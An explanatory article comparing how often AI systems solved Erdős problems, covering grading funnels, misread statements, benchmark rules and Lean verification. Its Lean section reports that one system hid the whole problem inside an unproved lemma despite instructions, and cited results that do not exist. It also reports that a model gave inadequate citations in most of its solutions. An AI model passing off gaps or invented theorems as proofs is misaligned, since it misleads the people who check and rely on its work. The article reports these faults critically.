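Five of the 13 answers behind the 1.9% are references to published solutions, so the figure is not a rate of successful proofs. Feng and colleagues emphasize the full count on Terence Tao's advice. They object that people who say AI is "accelerating science" often present only the successes and leave out the time mathematicians spend checking wrong answers, tracking down subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

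### From 700 problems to 13 answers

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate answers the Verifier passed | 212 | 30.3% |
| Candidates that people graded as right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Seemingly novel | 4 | 0.6% |

The first round of grading reduced the 212 candidates to 27 for the team's domain experts to review. The readers in that round accepted that they would make some mistakes. In the final count, 12 of the 212 had no definite grade, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed.

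Since 63 answers were technically correct and only 27 reached the experts, the first readers must have set aside at least 36 correct proofs, presumably because those proofs answered a trivial version of the question.

People had to review 53 candidate solutions for each novel result. It is unknown whether the Verifier also rejected correct solutions to some of the other 488 problems.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

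Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers missed what Erdős meant, usually because a term had more than one accepted meaning. The team had not given Aletheia the explanations of conventions on Bloom's website. For example, "convolution" can mean combining the values of two functions at pairs of numbers that add up to n (such as 2 and 4 for n = 6) or at pairs that multiply to n (such as 2 and 3). A proof about one kind of convolution usually doesn't apply to the other.

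In other cases the website or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem too easy. Leaving out even one word can do this, since the general question in Erdős-1040 would have had a trivial counterexample without the word "infinite".

Erdős-75, the problem about colouring infinite networks, was hard even though its statement was flawed. Aletheia answered it with a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson, which gives a network that needs uncountably many colours although any n of its points need at most log₂ log₂ n + 3. Any million of its points therefore need at most seven colours, so more than 142,000 of them can share a colour. No two of these are joined, as the problem requires.

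The database's version omits a condition that limits the network to ℵ₁ points, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Erdős stated this condition in two other papers. Under it, the other Google DeepMind model's solution of the stronger version fails. That solution is the network of pairs from an ordered set, with (x, y) joined to (y, z).

If the network has only ℵ₁ points, countably many colours are enough and it fails the main requirement, as a colouring from Feng and colleagues' write-up shows. There are then enough infinite strings of zeros and ones to give each element of the ordered set its own string. The colour of the pair (x, y) records the first place where the strings of x and y differ, together with x's digit there. If (x, y) and (y, z) had the same colour, the strings of x and y would have the same digit at a place where they differ, which is impossible. The model's solution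 works only because the flawed statement allows a larger network.

### AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind's next large search avoided most of the human checking by working in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes the system, AlphaProof Nexus, which starts from a formal statement with a placeholder where the proof should be. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write the proof and correct it using Lean's error messages. They can pass smaller steps to an older system, AlphaProof. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs to help decide which to continue.

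The team ran this system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, an open collection of unsolved problems written in Lean. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. That cost excludes spending on the other 344 statements, where the system could run up to 3,000 rounds of work before stopping.

One of the nine, problem 125, concerns sums a + b in which a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, for all large N. Counting doesn't rule this out, because there are about N^0.63 choices for a and N^0.5 for b, and so more than N pairs.

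But the sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest a below 243 is 121 and the largest b below 256 is 85, so every sum is either at most 206 or at least 243. AlphaProof Nexus used these near-coincidences repeatedly to prove that the share comes arbitrarily close to zero.

The count of nine overstates the number of problems solved. The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four unambiguously resolved (26, 125, 152 and 846). For problem 138, for example, the system proved only a variant. Aletheia's count of four is similarly overstated, since two of its novel results are partial.

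Tsoukalas and colleagues later gave the nine statements to a much simpler agent with only the language model and Lean. It solved all nine but cost more on the hardest ones. This resembles the test in which Gemini Deep Think solved eight of Aletheia's 13 problems without the separate checking procedure. Both tests used only problems that the full system had already solved, so they can't show how many the simpler system would have solved if it had run the original search by itself.

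### FrontierMath Erdős

Aletheia and AlphaProof Nexus attempted nearly every available problem. By contrast, for the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, the research group Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the hardest and most interesting of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He picked 65, stated as 68 conjectures in Lean. Each problem had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. None of Aletheia's four results comes close to that standard.

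*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a test of five AI models on 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures (3%). The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

GPT-6 Astra proved problem 126 for $247. The problem is about how many primes divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from a set of n different whole numbers. Erdős conjectured that this count must grow faster than log n. The model also disproved the conjecture in problem 74, which is about colouring infinite networks, for $218.

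GPT-6 Astra narrowly missed a third success with problem 1, because its solution cost $405 and so doesn't count towards the score. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers up to N in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ have this property, but some sets with a slightly smaller largest number also have it. For n = 4, the set {3, 5, 6, 7} reaches only 7, while the powers of 2 reach 8. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but GPT-6 Astra proved that N can be an arbitrarily small fraction of it.

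Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five conjectures. All these attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run. All 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's collection, according to its benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with any method and any budget, so it is not a benchmark score.

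### Why the rates can't be ranked

A search outside the Erdős problems had a much higher success rate. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes an attempt on 100 problems in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. Eight had been solved before the main test began, including five that the list wrongly described as open. The model solved nine of the 87 problems that remained after these and a few others were excluded.

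| Search | Date | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | December 2025 | 700 problems listed as open | 13, of which 4 seem new | 1.9% (0.6% new) |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Published May 2026 | 353 statements available in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | Published September 2026 | 68 conjectures chosen for difficulty and interest | 2 | 2.9% |
| Geometric analysis | Up to September 2026 | 87 open problems | 9 | 10.3% |

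The choice of problems probably affects these rates more than anything else. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. It proved 44 of them, or 8.9%, more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. GPT-6 Astra's 2.9% is more impressive than Aletheia's 1.9%, because Bloom had deliberately left out the obscure problems on which Aletheia had succeeded.

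The later searches also had fewer easy problems left, because AI systems and people had already solved some of them. A system of constant ability would therefore succeed less often in each new search.

The rules for counting differ as well. Aletheia gets credit for finding published solutions and for proofs that people repaired. FrontierMath Erdős counts a correct argument only if the model also writes a complete Lean proof within the budget. With so few successes, small changes in the rules can noticeably change a score. A $500 limit, for example, would have raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 2.9% to 4.4% by adding problem 1.

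### What a Lean check settles

If someone had first written the problems in Lean, it would have rejected Aletheia's 137 flawed answers before people had to read them, because Lean doesn't accept a proof with a gap or an invented theorem. Tsoukalas and colleagues found both faults in AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts. The system often left one lemma unproved that merely restated the whole problem, even when told not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly known results that didn't exist. Aletheia's Verifier accepted a similar error in Erdős-652, where the cited theorem had the wrong exponents.

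A proof can be checked in Lean only if every result it relies on also exists in Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model refuted in 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. Even the follow-up to Erdős-1051 was difficult to formalize. Zhang and colleagues report that Harmonic's system Aristotle failed on it after tens of hours, although their own system succeeded. Lean-based tests may therefore miss proofs that mathematicians would accept.

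Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. The first Lean version of problem 125 used natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers in a set approaches a limit. AlphaProof Nexus solved that version. The team then changed the statement to use lower density, which always exists, and the system solved the new version too. The unwanted first proof was useful here because it exposed the ambiguity.

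Something similar happened with Erdős-728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents a readable version of a Lean proof by Aristotle and describes in an appendix how that proof came about. Kevin Barreto's first solution settled one version of the problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had intended that version. Further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January that fully resolved the problem. Liu describes a larger dispute from September, when OpenAI released a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines on the equations of fluid flow and critics questioned whether its formal statement matched the informal one.

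A Lean statement has to specify which kind of convolution or density it uses, so Feng and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that formal verification can't help with misread problems at all. A person who knows Bloom's conventions could have prevented many of Aletheia's misreadings by writing the statements in Lean. But a faithful translation of the flawed version of Erdős-75 would still have lacked the limit on the network's size.

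Showing that an argument is new requires a separate search of the literature, and AI systems still don't reliably credit earlier work. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly solved seven of ten research problems in an October test, but the referees found adequate citations in only four of its ten solutions.

### AI mathematics since Aletheia's run

Aletheia's four results are minor by the standards of late 2026. Quanta Magazine calls the refutation of the unit distance conjecture in May the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November. Less than a year earlier, the best new result from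 Aletheia's search of 700 problems concerned a series that Erdős and Graham had expected to be irrational.
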